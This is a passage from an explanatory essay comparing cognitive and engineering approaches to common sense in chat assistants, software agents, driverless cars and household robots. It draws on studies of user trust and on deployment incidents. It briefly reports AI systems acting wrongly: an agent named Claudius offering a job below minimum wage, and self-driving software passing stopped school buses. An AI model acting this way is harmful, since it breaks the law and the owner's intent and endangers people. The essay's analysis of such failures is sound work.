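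They then used this network to estimate how well people's expectations fitted eight models. For a user willing to rely on a model when at least 50% sure of it, GPT-4 fitted best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. For a user who has to be 99% sure, it fitted worst, at 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The ranking is weak evidence for that, because the eight scores at 99% lie between 0.379 and 0.392 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions. It is more telling that all eight scores at this threshold imply people would give each model roughly a 60% chance of success on the questions it got wrong.

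Newer experiments suggest that such expectations are slow to change. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Its accuracy differed between tasks, but people carried their opinion of it from one to the next. A rating 10 points higher after one task predicted a starting rating 3 to 4 points higher in the next. Within a task, people revised their opinion in the right direction, but at about half the rate given by Bayes' rule. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), likewise found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't.

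*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people lose more trust in an AI tool when it fails at easy tasks than when it fails at hard ones. In the study, 577 people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams and then bid real money to use it. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one error to $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 when the errors were on easy diagrams and $0.25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could be chance. The easy diagrams were simply less complex, so the result may not extend to advice as odd as walking to a car wash. But it does undermine the idea that users will automatically become wary after seeing a machine fail at something simple.

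The cognitive strategy's answer to this problem is that a machine that reasoned as people do would fail where people fail, so users would know when to check it. Brachman makes a version of this argument in TechTalks, saying that people are predictable enough to trust. But a machine that only partly resembled people could be worse than one that didn't resemble them at all. According to earlier research cited in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), people automatically expect human-like interfaces to be better at tasks that suit human intelligence. A fluent, friendly assistant with poor common sense may therefore attract trust that it doesn't deserve.

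A system can be predictable without resembling a person. Anthis and colleagues point out that a calculator is nothing like a person, yet everyone knows what to expect of it. Simple limits can make an AI product predictable too. For example, customers can easily learn that an assistant only takes bookings.

### Four products compared

Each strategy's usefulness depends on how the product handles its mistakes. The table gives a reasonable version of each strategy for four products.

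| Product | Strategy | What the developer builds | Evidence of safety | Failures that remain | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Cognitive | A step that infers the user's goal before answering | Selectivity on new pairs of questions | Goals and facts that the step leaves out | Research systems |
| Chat assistant | Engineering | Training on known failures, tested prompts, fewer topics | Failure rate in a random sample of real conversations | Constraints nobody has tested | In use |
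| Software agent | Cognitive | A model of what its owner wants, used before each action | Results on vague instructions | Confident misreadings | Research systems |
| Software agent | Engineering | Restricted permissions, spending limits, human approval, backups | Proof that it cannot take certain actions | Bad decisions within the limits | In use |
| Driverless car | Cognitive | Inference of what drivers and pedestrians know and intend | Accuracy of predictions in recorded traffic | People whose goals it misjudges | Mostly research |
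| Driverless car | Engineering | An operating domain, safe distances, simulation, remote help | Miles driven, violations, proofs about distances | New situations, failures across a whole fleet | In use in some areas |
| Household robot | Cognitive | A physics simulator and a helper that infers goals | Trials in unfamiliar rooms | Materials and goals missing from its models | Laboratory |
| Household robot | Engineering | A few fixed skills, limits on force and speed, safety rules | Trials in many homes, measured forces | Dangers that look like ordinary tasks | Single-purpose machines only |

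A person usually reads a chat assistant's answer before it can cause harm, and can notice a mistake such as a plan that leaves the car at home. This makes early release less risky, but the users who trust the assistant most are the least likely to catch its mistakes. Inferring the user's goal first would help with vague requests, but AutoToM needed many model calls for a small gain on everyday questions. For most developers, it is cheaper to start by fixing known failures and testing the assistant on matched pairs of questions. Prompts also need to be tested on matched pairs. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one conversation in a thousand contains a common-sense failure, a developer would have to grade about 3,000 random conversations and find no failures.

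A software agent can act before anybody reads its reasoning, so limits on its actions matter more. In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 orders and makes a $500 mistake in 1% of them, for a loss of $50,000. Better inference of what customers want might halve the number of mistakes and reduce the loss to $25,000. Capping the cost of each mistake at $20 would reduce it to $2,000, and doing both would reduce it to $1,000. Such limits work however poor the agent's judgment is, which is why Replit separated its databases and Anthropic kept control of payments. But a spending cap wouldn't have stopped Claudius from offering someone a job at less than the minimum wage. The agent still needs to understand what its owner would want. An assistant like CLIPS, which combines a person's words with their actions, is a promising design for that, but it would first need a way to handle goals that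 nobody has listed.

Driverless cars have the most evidence from real use, including evidence of failure. In the school-bus violations, the software wrongly treated the bus as a vehicle waiting to get past. A fixed rule is safer here than using intuitive psychology to infer the driver's wishes, because the law already requires cars to stay put while the stop arm is out. The rule works only if the car and any remote worker recognize the bus. Inference is more useful where no rule settles the matter, as when a child looks across the road at a ball. A developer could use the inferred goal only to make the car more careful. If the inference were wrong, the car would slow down unnecessarily, and the safe-distance rule would still apply.

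Household robots need common sense most and are the least ready. They have to handle soup, cloth and eggs, which simple physics engines can't simulate, and each home is arranged differently. Even picking things up is unreliable. At a failure rate of 7%, close to that of the University of Utah's robots, a robot that picked up 50 things a day would fail three or four times. Force limits make contact with people less dangerous, but they don't stop a robot from setting a soft toy on a hot stove, and written safety rules don't catch every such case. A household robot therefore needs a combination of strategies. A simulator could reject movements that would knock something over, written rules could cover known hazards, and restricting the robot to doing laundry or cleaning floors would reduce the number of movements and hazards to account for.

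### Where the strategies already meet

Deployed systems already mix the two strategies, though usually loosely. Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do and also stay within an operating domain. Predicting people's behavior from data serves the same purpose as the cognitive strategy, but it only counts as that strategy if a theory of how people reason shapes the prediction. InterviewMate's STAR prompt and Claudius's required research both borrow habits that help people at work.

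In a closer combination, a learned network suggests options and a model of the situation tests them. Lake and colleagues point to AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go in 2016. Its network proposed promising moves, and a search through possible continuations tested them. Kambhampati and colleagues propose a similar structure that pairs language models with programs that check their output. The rules of Go were complete and available from the start, but a developer has to write or learn the rules for errands, shops and kitchens.

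The direct tests of the AGENT planner, CLIPS and AutoToM against neural networks used animations, puzzles and short stories. None involved a deployed product, so a developer can't use them to decide how to divide a budget between the strategies.

A fairer test would compare two versions of the same product, with the same underlying model and operating limits. One team would add a component that infers goals or simulates outcomes, and the other would use the same amount of money and computation to add examples, prompts and ordinary checkers. Graders who didn't know which version they were reading would count missed constraints and needless caution, both on new matched pairs and on a random sample of real requests. They would need roughly 4,700 requests per version to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one. A popular chat assistant handles that many in a short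 time. Fatal car accidents are millions of times rarer per mile than these failures are per request, so the same comparison would take far more driving than any fleet could do before the software changed.
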